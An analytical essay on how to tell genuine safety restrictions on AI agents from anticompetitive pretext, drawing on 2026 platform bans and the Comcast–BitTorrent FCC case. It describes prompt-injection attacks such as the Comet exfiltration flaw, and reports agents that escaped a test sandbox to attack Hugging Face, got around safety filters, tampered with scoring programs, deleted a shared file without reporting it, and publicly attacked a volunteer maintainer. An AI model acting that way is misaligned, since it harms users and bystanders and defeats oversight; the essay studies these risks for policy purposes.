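# Telling Genuine Safety Restrictions on AI Agents from Exclusionary Pretext

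## What platforms restrict, and what pretext means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying shoes or booking a flight. It usually depends on systems that belong to someone else. An agent that books a hotel has to use the hotel's website, often goes through a phone's operating system, and may run on a model from yet another company. The owner of any such system is a platform. Platforms limit what agents may do, usually citing safety or the integrity of their systems. Many of them also sell something that competes with the agent, or worry that the agent will come between them and their customers. A limit can therefore protect users, keep out a rival, or do both, and the platform will often publish the same reason in each case.

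Several large companies shut out AI agents within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. The Verge reported in October that major websites were blocking people who used Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent from Instinct; Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) carries a long extract. Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets. The review site Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Users complained that their agents no longer worked on Cars.com and Amtrak.

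Charles Schwab, the American brokerage, gave security as its reason for blocking AI agents from logging in on clients' behalf. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told a conference of financial advisers that the firm uses technology to stop these log-ins, and that a particular agent might try 30 to 50 times in a week. He had told investors earlier in October that such log-ins were not a safe way for clients to reach Schwab. JPMorgan Chase and other banks have similar blocks.

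United Airlines followed on 11 November with a written ban. In a statement quoted by Vasile (2026) in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, the airline justifies the ban on the grounds that customers who share their log-in details with an outside assistant may expose sensitive information, that the assistant may buy things or spend miles by mistake, and that its actions could break federal aviation rules.

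### What an agent does

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out some of that text as instructions. The basic unit is the tool call, a request by an agent to another program or service to do something or return data. Say a user wants to fly to Denver on Friday. The model writes a request for Friday's fares in a form the airline's system accepts, and the software around the model sends it. The fares come back as text, which the model reads before it writes the next request, perhaps one to buy. United's ban stops that purchase. (Reading has its dangers too, since a hostile page can contain text meant to turn the agent against its user, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.)

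Persistent memory is information an agent keeps between sessions or can draw from stored user data, such as the user's preference for aisle seats or the hotel she chose last time. A mail service might let an agent read a hotel confirmation but forbid it to keep a copy, so the user has to find the message again before her next trip.

Background execution means running a task when the user is not looking at the app, including tasks scheduled for later. An agent might check a fare every night at 2 a.m. and buy a ticket if it drops below $200. If the phone's operating system suspends any app that is off the screen, the check never runs.

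The blocks of autumn 2026 all applied to tool calls. Limits on memory and background work attract less notice, probably because users see only an agent that forgets things or runs late, and they blame the agent.

### The forms a restriction takes

*The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026), a February essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sorts platforms' policies into hard exclusion, guardrails and shared protocols. Finer categories are more useful for judging the platforms' motives.

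| Form | What the agent meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | A contract term or technical block that applies however carefully the agent behaves | eBay's user agreement excludes "buy-for-me agents", as Rinehart notes |
| Licence fee | Access for makers that pay | Yelp's data licence |
| Certification | Access only for agents that the platform or an outside body has approved | United's statement bars "unauthorized" agents, which leaves room for authorised ones |
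| Rate limit | A cap on requests per minute or per day | A shop allows enough searches for a person browsing but too few for an agent comparing 500 products (an illustration) |
| Extra consent screens | A step that the user must confirm by hand | Shopify requires a human review step in purchases by agents |
| Missing interface | No connection meant for software, so the agent must work the site as a person would | An agent outside Schwab's approved channels has only the client's own log-in to use |

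Platforms mix these forms. Schwab refuses agents that log in as the client, but it lets language models connect through a server it controls. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to AI models. Clients already trade through these connections, and Wurster says that use is growing, but Schwab does not let the connected models move money. It gives financial advisers a read-only link to Anthropic's Claude, and it is giving retail investors its own assistant, Charley. By contrast, Robinhood, a competing broker, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each transaction.

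How severe a restriction looks is a poor guide to its effect. A consent screen seems mild, but if the user must confirm every purchase, an agent cannot book a low fare that appears while the user is asleep. A missing interface can be the most complete barrier, and it is the hardest to challenge because the platform has not refused anything and does not have to give a reason.

Some blocks are unintentional. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, points out that some agents trip the anti-bot systems that sites run against scrapers and fraud. Such accidents are likely because the available controls are blunt. A site can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, found that most programs fetching a page at a user's request ignore it.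 To stop them, a site has to refuse the request at its server, or at the delivery network in front of it, based on the name the visiting software gives. Fox adds that some sites block AI crawlers without knowing it. A user whose agent fails on Amtrak's site cannot tell whether Amtrak meant to block it. But if a company learns of an accidental block and leaves it in place, it has made a decision, and it is fair to ask for the reason.

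### Safety gating, pretext and mixed motive

Safety gating means restricting access in order to reduce a risk to users, systems or third parties. The term depends on a rule's aim, so a rule that works badly can still be safety gating.

A safety reason is a pretext when a platform gives it in place of the reason that actually explains the restriction. The safety reason can still be true. Agents do sometimes buy the wrong thing, and a shop could cite that fact to justify blocking a rival's agent when its only concern is losing customers. Proof that a risk exists therefore does not rule out pretext, though proof that the risk is imaginary is strong evidence of it.

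A mixed-motive restriction serves a real safety aim and also disadvantages a rival, and the platform wants both results. This is probably the most common case among large companies, where the security and sales teams may each have asked for the same rule for different reasons. The word "pretext" fits this case least well, because the stated reason explains only part of the rule.

Some of the reasons United gave for banning AI agents don't explain how broad the ban is. The travel blog One Mile at Time's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026) sets out the new contract wording, which forbids passengers to use an agent to make, modify or service a ticket or to buy any product. The wording covers agents "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Preventing unintended purchases doesn't explain that clause, since a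 passenger who checks and approves an order intends the purchase. United also cited a federal rule that passengers must confirm in person that their bags hold no banned items, but that has little to do with buying a seat upgrade. Concern about shared passwords does fit the clause, because a password is just as exposed when the passenger approves the order. United may also have written a broad rule for simplicity. The gap between the stated reasons and the rule therefore justifies further questions, but not a stronger conclusion.

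Several things look like pretext from outside and are not.

A safety restriction based on an honest mistake is not pretext. Schwab and Robinhood face much the same risk, that an agent will spend a customer's money wrongly, but they have written nearly opposite rules. One of them may have badly misjudged the risk. A company that honestly overrates a danger has still given its real reason, and evidence about losses is the way to change its mind. Accusing it of bad faith would be unfair and would probably make it less willing to reconsider.

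Yelp's rule is different again because it is openly commercial. MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Looks To Be Building Ad Network* (2026) reported the licensing deal in July, and by August people could reserve a table or join a waitlist through Yelp in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026). Neely calls Yelp's position "a price list, not a principle". An open refusal to deal can still break competition law, and a fee can be set so high that it amounts to a ban, but those are complaints about the terms and don't require proof of a hidden motive.

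A sound rule can also hurt a rival. Suppose Schwab is right that no software should log in with a client's password. The rule still restricts Meta, and Schwab has reason to welcome that, because fear of Muse, which Meta unveiled in September, sent Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session. But a company may benefit from a rule it would have adopted anyway. Harm to a competitor is a reason to investigate, but many competition arguments mistakenly treat it as proof of pretext.

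### Two errors and who pays for them

Anyone who judges these restrictions, whether a regulator, a court or a customer choosing a bank, can be wrong in two ways. They can accept the safety reason and leave in place a rule whose real purpose is to keep a competitor out, or they can mistake a genuine protection for a pretext and order the platform to drop it.

The first error harms users, mostly without their noticing. They get the platform's own assistant when they might have had a better one, and they do by hand what an agent could have done. The error also harms agent makers, especially small ones. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta signed up Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers, according to Slashdot's extract. A start-up with ten employees could not easily have done the same. In Neely's summary, Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a business that turns away a personal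 agent turns away the customer using it. The point is fair but also self-interested, and Meta itself faced a European antitrust investigation for restricting rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

The second error hurts fewer people but hurts them more. A customer finds her account empty, the bank refunds her or disputes her claim, and its other customers share the cost. Platforms would also have to rebuild their systems for outside software.

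Rinehart's essay presents the arguments for and against access. It cites Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas, who argue that users have a right to deploy an agent as long as it logs in as the user from the user's own browser, does only what the user has asked, declares that it is an agent and whom it serves, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. On this view, a person who may hire a human travel agent should also be allowed to use an artificial one. Rinehart replies that a mandate would override private contracts before standards have settled. He adds that human shoppers are slow, while a user's agent can run in many copies at once, at a speed and volume that today's shops never planned for. Human travel agents also have duties to their clients that do not yet apply to software.

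The first of Fradkin and Imas's conditions relies on the user's own credentials, a practice Schwab and United say is dangerous. An agent that honestly identifies itself also gives the platform the name it needs to block that agent, so a duty of honesty on agents makes little sense unless platforms also owe some duty not to refuse them arbitrarily. Rinehart's worry about speed is a better argument for a rate limit than for a ban.

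The two errors also differ in how easy they are to correct. Where customers can leave, wrongful exclusion partly corrects itself. An investor who wants an agent to trade can move to Robinhood, and if Robinhood's customers come to little harm, Schwab's caution will get harder to defend. Changing operating systems is harder. The stakes also vary, since a wrong restaurant booking usually does little harm. It seems reasonable to demand less proof of danger from a bank that stops agents moving money than from a site that stops them reserving tables, and to demand more from any platform its users cannot easily leave.

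### The counterfactual question

To sort these cases, it helps to ask whether the platform would impose the same rule if the agent's maker were not a competitor. If it would, the rule is not a pretext, though it may still be a mistake. If it would impose no rule at all, the safety reason it gives is a pretext. Often it would most likely impose a milder rule, such as a consent screen instead of a ban. Its motives are then mixed, and the difference between the two rules measures how much of the restriction is due to the rivalry.

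We can't observe how Schwab would treat Meta if Meta were not a threat, so we have to rely on comparisons. A useful one is Schwab's treatment of Anthropic, which is a partner. Schwab is offering independent advisers a $4,800 credit towards Claude subscriptions, but it still limits the advisers' Claude link to reading data. Since Schwab limits even a partner this tightly, it is probably sincere about the risk. The comparison is weaker evidence of why Schwab admits some companies to its approved channel and not others. Schwab has its own assistant to promote, which could influence that choice.

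For this question, "competitor" should include any company that could take over a platform's dealings with its customers, whatever that company sells. A narrow reading would miss Meta as a rival to United because Meta does not fly aircraft. But if agents come to control shopping and booking, according to Aviation Week, airlines risk losing influence over pricing, extras, loyalty and the customer relationship, much as hotels gave up power to online travel agencies decades ago.

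United's wording is mixed evidence on this test. It is broad enough to cover an AI-enabled browser that fills in the booking form for a blind passenger, which poses no commercial threat to United. That breadth looks more like caution, or careless drafting, than a move against Meta. Better evidence will come when United starts to authorise agents. The security reason will have held up if United approves any maker that can keep passwords safe, but it will explain little if approval goes only to makers that leave United in charge of the sale.

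## When a security reason is real

Asking whether Schwab or United would be more lenient with a friendlier company makes sense only if the dangers they cite are real, and mostly they are. Outside agents bring six main risks: hostile text can hijack them, they may hold their users' passwords, they make mistakes, their memory can be corrupted, they run unsupervised, and they can overload servers. Researchers have measured hijacking far better than the other risks, so the weight a security reason deserves depends partly on which risk the platform cites.

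### Hijacked agents

Any review, email or web page that an agent reads can carry a prompt injection. David C explains why such attacks are hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form. Programmers prevent it by making databases treat whatever a visitor types as data, never as a command. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider without them can trick into using them. The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that only looks up fares can do little harm, while one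 that is logged in to a bank can move the user's money. The user loses that money first, and the bank loses too if it refunds her.

In its August 2025 post *Agentic Browser Security*, the browser maker Brave described a flaw in Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity (Amazon has since sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping on its site). When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, text planted there could make it collect the user's email address and a one-time login code from other sites and send them to the attacker. The usual barriers between websites did not prevent this, because Comet was acting as the user on all of them. Brave reported the flaw in late July, and Perplexity issued a fix within days. Brave found that fix incomplete. A later one appeared to work, but Brave added after publishing that Perplexity had still not fully fixed the flaw. Perplexity told reporters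 that it had worked with Brave and fixed the flaw. In October Brave described a related weakness, in which Comet picked up instructions from text in screenshots that was too faint for a person to notice.

A competitor's security complaint can be sound. Brave had something to gain from Perplexity's embarrassment because it was building its own AI browsing assistant, but Perplexity accepted the original finding and changed its product.

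*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed, which Brave's demonstration did not. It reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and with British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool calls, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only weakly more robust.

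The competition gave attackers more help than they would usually get. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right for the scenarios but less so for the averages, which combine attempts by a few very skilled people with many clumsy ones. A practised attacker would probably beat the average. The organisers had also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models.

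Real attackers can also keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, in which one attempt got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. Rates against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, or about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figure at 100 is much lower, so attacks apparently succeed early on some tasks and keep failing on others however long the attacker persists. If so, a platform could remove much of the danger by closing a few weak functions to agents, which would restrict users far less than a ban.

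### What defences achieve

Anthropic has published the most detailed before-and-after figures. Its browser tests on the Claude 4.5 models used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat reported figures from the company's February 2026 system card (the safety document it issues with a model) for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a newer model.

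| Test | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 13.8% | 1.9% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 model, computer use, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% | The Decoder |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The computer-use figures are much worse partly because they count any success within 200 attempts.

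Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it holds only when the user has turned on a protective mode in Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork. One layer of that mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and another blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Another company's agent built on the same model does not automatically have either layer, so a shop that sees "Opus 5" in a visitor's description of itself cannot tell from that whether the agent has these protections. Even with them, zero successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were about 2%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet, and attackers will invent methods that no sample contains.

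OpenAI and Google publish less than Anthropic about prompt injection tests. In a comparison that VentureBeat compiled from spring 2026 documents, Anthropic had tested four uses of its models for prompt injection, OpenAI had tested one (connections to other services) against known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A platform that admitted agents based on their makers' published failure rates would penalize the company that tested most thoroughly. It would do better to ask every maker for the same test.

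OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic has called it far from solved. The NCSC's judgement is the firmest because it concerns how language models work, not how well any one of them scores. David C expects that prompt injection may never be stopped in the way that programmers stopped database attacks, and he warns buyers against products that claim to stop it. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

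Platforms can fairly quote all this. But a risk that no one can remove also applies to the platform's own assistant, so the fact that the risk is permanent can't by itself explain why only outsiders are kept out. And the NCSC doesn't recommend avoiding agents in general. David C wants ordinary software to enforce hard limits on what the system can do, and logs that would reveal an attacker's early failed attempts. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that while a model handles text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent couldn't buy anything while reading strangers' reviews, because strangers can't spend the user's money.

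The person who proposed this rule admitted that it would "massively limit" what agents can do, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. For example, it forbids an agent from reading 20 reviews and then buying the best kettle for a user, although a confirmation screen before the purchase would restore most of the convenience.

### Passwords, mistakes, memory, schedules and load

**Shared passwords.** A user who gives an agent her brokerage password lets it do everything she can do herself, including change the password. If someone breaks into the agent maker's systems, every customer's account is exposed at once. The broker also can't tell from its records whether the client or the software placed an order, which makes disputes hard to settle. Customers and brokers share these losses, so Schwab and United have a real complaint. The remedy is for the platform to let the user give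 a particular agent a separate key that opens only certain functions and that either the user or the platform can cancel. Banks and email services have connected outside apps this way for years. A platform that offers such a key has a strong case for refusing password log-ins, but one that offers no alternative to the password has helped create the danger it complains about.

**Actions the user did not intend.** Agents also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent was asked to free up space in a store of shared files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or occasionally to use a service illegitimately,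 in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The rate is low, but a popular agent produces so many outputs that such attempts could still be numerous.

An agent can harm someone other than its user. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an agent built on the OpenClaw software. According to Anthropic, the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A purchase confirmation would not have prevented that. A spending cap, an undo period and a confirmation before payment deal with most of the harm from ordinary shopping. For public posts, the equivalent is a human check before anything is published under the agent's name.

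**Corrupted memory.** An attack that reaches an agent's persistent memory can outlast the session. For example, a false note that the user's landlord has a new bank account might sit there for weeks before the agent acts on it, and by then the user has little chance of tracing it. Memory can also go wrong gradually. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines agents that drift as they add to their own memory and tools, and finds that written instructions to behave give only superficial protection. Good measurements are scarce. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran confined each attack to a single turn, so it could not capture the harm from a false note that an agent acts on weeks later.

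The user bears most of this harm, and the best protections belong in the agent, which should let her read and delete what it remembers and see where each item came from. A platform has a stronger case for limiting memory when the agent would store other people's information, such as messages from her friends.

**Unattended tasks.** An agent running in the background makes the same kinds of errors as one running in the foreground, but the user isn't there to notice them. Her absence matters less than it might seem, because agents in the competition did harm and then reported a normal result. Watching the screen would not have helped much unless she read the full log of tool calls. Asking her to confirm at the moment of payment protects her better than requiring the app to be open. For a fare check at 2 a.m., she could approve a maximum price in advance, let the permission expire after a month,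 and receive a message after each purchase.

**Load on servers.** An agent can request as many pages in a minute as a shopper views in a week, and the site owner pays for the extra capacity while other visitors wait. A platform should easily be able to show from its server records how many requests came from agents and what they cost. If it can't, there is reason to doubt that load was the motive. Schwab's complaint about repeated log-in attempts, for instance, must be about security, since no brokerage would notice the traffic from a few dozen attempts a week.

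### Safeguards from narrow to broad

Logging is the mildest safeguard because it restricts nothing, and it helps with all six risks by letting people see afterwards what the agent did. Limited permissions remove some functions, confirmation adds work for the user, rate limits slow even harmless requests, and a ban blocks the agent entirely.

| Risk | Who bears the harm | Narrow safeguard | Broader safeguard | When a ban is defensible |
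|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The user, and the platform if it refunds her | Permissions that shrink while the agent reads outside text | Confirmation before each payment or message | The agent could do irreversible harm and its maker offers no test results |
| Shared passwords | The user and the platform | A separate key with limited functions | A block on all password log-ins | Rarely, once a separate key exists |
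| Unintended actions | The user, the seller, bystanders | Spending cap, undo period | Confirmation before payment or posting | Mistakes are large and final, as with transfers of savings |
| Corrupted memory | The user, and people whose data the agent holds | Memory the user can inspect and delete | A bar on storing certain data | For memory of very sensitive records only |
| Unattended tasks | The user | Expiry date, notice after each run | Payments wait for the user's approval | For high-stakes actions only |
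| Load on servers | The site owner and other visitors | Rate limit for each user | Lower limit for agents as a class | The agent's maker evades the limit |

Safeguards designed for one risk usually don't work well against another. A rate limit does nothing about a shared password, and a confirmation screen won't keep a server from being overloaded. A platform that cites one risk but applies the safeguard for another should explain why, though it may simply have used a control it already had.

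Confirmation also works less well when it is frequent, which the table doesn't show. People who approve 20 screens a day stop reading them. For confirmation to protect anyone, a platform should ask for it rarely, and only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Agents differ in how they behave

Some makers' agents are riskier than others, so a platform can sometimes justify admitting one and refusing another. The best recent evidence is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus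 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Faisal reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

A gap between 1% and 60% is large enough to justify different treatment, but a small gap is not. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a platform that admitted an agent at 4% and refused one at 8% would be relying on a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

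The ranking also changes with the risk. On Gray Swan's prompt injection test, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A bookshop worried about planted text in reviews should look at that test. A company that lets agents into its shared files has more reason to care about cheating. A platform that says its partner's agent is safer hasn't given a complete reason until it names the risk.

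Gray Swan has a commercial interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and releases the data. The British government's AI Security Institute provides a useful check by measuring cheating separately. It counts an agent as cheating when the agent goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule, and it uses an AI monitor to review the full record of each run. Because the monitor misses some cases, the institute presents its figures as minimums.

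Both projects test models in settings that the testers built, whereas a shop deals with finished products that have their own permissions and filters. The results are good evidence for refusing an agent if its maker has no better evidence, but they are weaker if the maker can produce tests of the actual product.

### Does it matter who owns the agent?

On one view, risk depends on an agent's properties, not its owner, so two agents with the same model, permissions and protective software are equally dangerous to a bank's customers whether the bank or Meta runs them. The tracker partly supports this, because models from the same company differ so much. Gray Swan recorded cheating in 8.0% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5. A rule that admits or refuses agents by company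 name will be wrong about some of that company's products and out of date about the rest within months.

When an agent does harm, somebody has to answer for it and repair it, and both depend on the owner. Three incidents from 2026 show the difference this makes. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* recounts how, in October, agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. They reached no private data, but Epoch still had to deal with the intrusion, and it could at least name a company to take it up with. The matplotlib volunteer had no such company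 to contact, because the agent that attacked him ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that individuals run for themselves.

The reply is right that ownership matters, but it doesn't follow that rivals are worse owners. The injured party needs an owner who responds, fixes the fault quickly, hands over the records and can pay for the damage. Platforms can write these requirements down and apply them to everyone. Meta could meet them as easily as any of Schwab's partners. A start-up with ten employees might struggle to meet an insurance requirement, so a platform that cares about small makers would scale the required cover to what the agent can do.

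Security arguments based on the power to fix faults are harder to judge. A bank can repair its own assistant right away, but it has to wait for the maker to repair an outside agent, as Brave waited for Perplexity. (Apple's security objections to EU measures that would open its operating system rest partly on this loss of control.) The bank can still cancel an outside agent's key in seconds, which stops further payments just as surely as a repair would. But if the agent has already copied data into its own memory, the bank has to trust the maker to delete it, whereas it could delete the data from its own assistant itself. This is a fair reason to set stricter limits on what outside agents may store, even when they score as well as the platform's own, but a much weaker reason to stop them from booking a table.

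## Does the restriction fit its reason? Comcast and BitTorrent

A real danger justifies some restriction, but not always the one a platform has chosen. Regulators faced this problem long before AI agents. In 2007 Comcast, then the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, was secretly breaking off customers' file transfers over BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. It later said the transfers were congesting its network, and congestion was a real problem. In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, still ruled three to two that the practice was unreasonable. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) remains useful because the majority judged the practice by how well it fitted its stated reason, so it did not have to prove what Comcast's managers intended.

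The FCC was enforcing an early version of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some lawful traffic over the rest. In a 2005 policy statement, it had said that consumers may access the lawful content and run the applications they choose, subject to "reasonable network management". Comcast relied on that exception, which lets providers treat traffic differently for technical reasons.

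### How Comcast stopped the transfers

An ordinary download comes from one central server. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer program, meaning that users' computers exchange files directly. It splits a file into pieces that the people downloading it swap with each other, so each computer uploads while it downloads. A small publisher can distribute a long film cheaply this way because its viewers' connections carry most of the traffic. Many people used BitTorrent for piracy, but the video company Vuze and established companies such as CBS and Twentieth Century Fox used it to distribute video legally.

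All this uploading strains a cable network, where neighbours share a line. A modem has to request a slot before it sends data, and requests from many modems at once can collide and delay everyone, as Comcast engineers explained in slides for a workshop on peer-to-peer traffic. In its February 2008 comments to the FCC, Comcast (2008) cited research on a line shared by a few hundred households. Fifteen BitTorrent users were enough to make web pages load 2.5 times more slowly and to push the delay on internet phone calls past 150 milliseconds, the limit for matching the quality of an ordinary phone call.

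Two computers that exchange data over the internet usually hold open a connection under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). If one detects a serious fault, it sends the other a reset packet, a short message to drop the connection and start again. Comcast's remedy used equipment from a company called Sandvine that inspected customers' traffic and counted peer-to-peer uploads. When the count in an area passed a threshold, the equipment sent reset packets to both computers, and each packet appeared to come from the computer at the other end. Both computers then closed the connection, and neither user could tell that Comcast had ended the transfer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared Comcast to a telephone operator who imitates each caller's voice to tell the other that the call is over.

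Comcast objected to the word "forged". It compared a reset packet to the busy signal that makes a fax machine redial, since BitTorrent also retries automatically. But Comcast's customers, unlike a caller who hears a busy signal, did not know what had happened.

Comcast also sold video on demand, and a customer who got a film through BitTorrent had less reason to buy it from Comcast. The company's pay-per-view revenue had grown 22% in 2007, and it had begun to offer on-demand programmes online, where they competed directly with BitTorrent sites. Comcast had a real engineering problem, but it also had a commercial reason to like this way of solving it.

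### Comcast's changing account

The dates of Comcast's public statements come from *Comcast Timeline*, compiled from press reports by Free Press, the advocacy group behind the complaint. In May 2007, Robb Topolski, a former software quality engineer at Intel, wrote on an internet forum that Comcast was using Sandvine's equipment against BitTorrent. After a news site reported widespread blocking in August, a Comcast spokesman said that the company blocked no application and slowed no traffic, and that it called the few customers whose use was excessive. In September, Comcast assured EFF that it was not deliberately degrading any kind of traffic.

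On 19 October the Associated Press (AP) published tests that contradicted this. Three days later a Comcast executive conceded that the company sometimes delayed peer-to-peer transfers. In its February comments Comcast told the FCC that it did so "only during periods of peak network congestion". Topolski then filed results showing the same interference at every hour of the day. For Comcast's account to be right, he wrote, his neighbourhood would have to be equally congested all day, every day of the year. On 10 July 2008 Comcast admitted that its system acted regardless of overall congestion or the time of day.

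The last change has a fairly innocent explanation. In a letter of 21 July, Comcast (2008) enclosed a sworn declaration by Mitch Bowling, the executive in charge of its internet service, who said the company used the number of uploads in an area to measure likely congestion. An engineer who thinks of the upload count that way could honestly write that the system acts only at times of congestion. But the count was a poor measure, because many people can be uploading at 4 a.m. on a line with plenty of room.

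The denials of August and September are harder to excuse. The spokesman may not have known what the engineers were doing, but that excuse weakens each time a company repeats the denial. Comcast also changed its position only after outsiders produced evidence. A company that was simply correcting mistakes would probably have corrected one unprompted. The FCC concluded that Comcast would not have behaved this way if it had believed its practice was reasonable.

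That inference is plausible but a little hasty. Comcast had another reason for secrecy, since details would help users get around the system, and companies also hide defensible practices to avoid bad publicity. Its false statements are good evidence that it expected customers to object. They are much weaker evidence that it was protecting its video business, because its stated purpose, managing excessive use, stayed nearly the same while its description of what it did changed. A platform that cites passwords, then server load, then federal regulations has changed its stated purpose, which is stronger evidence of pretext.

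### The measurements

Several outsiders, including researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, measured the interference, and the FCC compared their results with Comcast's figures.

| Who measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Tried to share a file over Comcast connections in several parts of the country | Interference, with some transfers blocked outright |
| EFF | Compared the packets that one computer sent with those that the other received | Reset packets that neither computer had sent |
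| Topolski | Repeated uploads from his own connection at different hours | About 40% of BitTorrent uploads cut, and every upload on Gnutella, another peer-to-peer network |
| Max Planck Institute | Tests on Comcast customers' connections | 20% to 80% of peer-to-peer uploads cut, depending on the time of day |
| Vuze | Over a million machine-hours on more than a thousand networks | Comcast customers' connections interrupted more consistently and persistently than any other provider's |
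| Comcast | Its own network data | About 10% of peer-to-peer uploads cut; a fifth of those could not restart within a minute |

The 10% and 40% figures can both be true, because Comcast's is an average over a network that included places where uploads seldom reached the threshold, while many of the outside tests came from people who already suspected a problem. The Max Planck results are the most informative about timing. Interference rose and fell during the day, which fits a system triggered by the number of uploads, but it never dropped below 20%, which does not fit a system that acts only at the peak.

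Vuze was hardly neutral. It wanted Comcast's customers to watch its videos, and it had asked the FCC for rules against this kind of interference. Its comparison is still valuable, because peer-to-peer connections also fail for ordinary reasons, and a count from Comcast's network alone can't separate those failures from deliberate ones. If other providers' customers lose fewer connections while using the same software, the difference needs explaining. (Working out how large a difference is meaningful takes statistical tests, which apply to AI agents too.)

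Comcast objected that AP's reporters had tested with a copy of the King James Bible that existed on only one computer. In normal use, Comcast argued, someone whose connection breaks gets the same pieces from another member of the swarm and never notices. This is a good point about popular files, but it doesn't help a person who holds the only copy. Topolski could not share his rare wax-cylinder recordings of early popular songs at all. A new film-maker who releases her work on BitTorrent is in the same position on the first day, so the practice was hardest on small publishers.

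### What the FCC asked of Comcast

Free Press only had to make an initial showing that the practice kept customers from running lawful programs or reaching lawful content. Comcast then had to prove that the practice was reasonable. Comcast was the right party to bear that burden because it knew how its equipment worked, and outsiders could only probe it.

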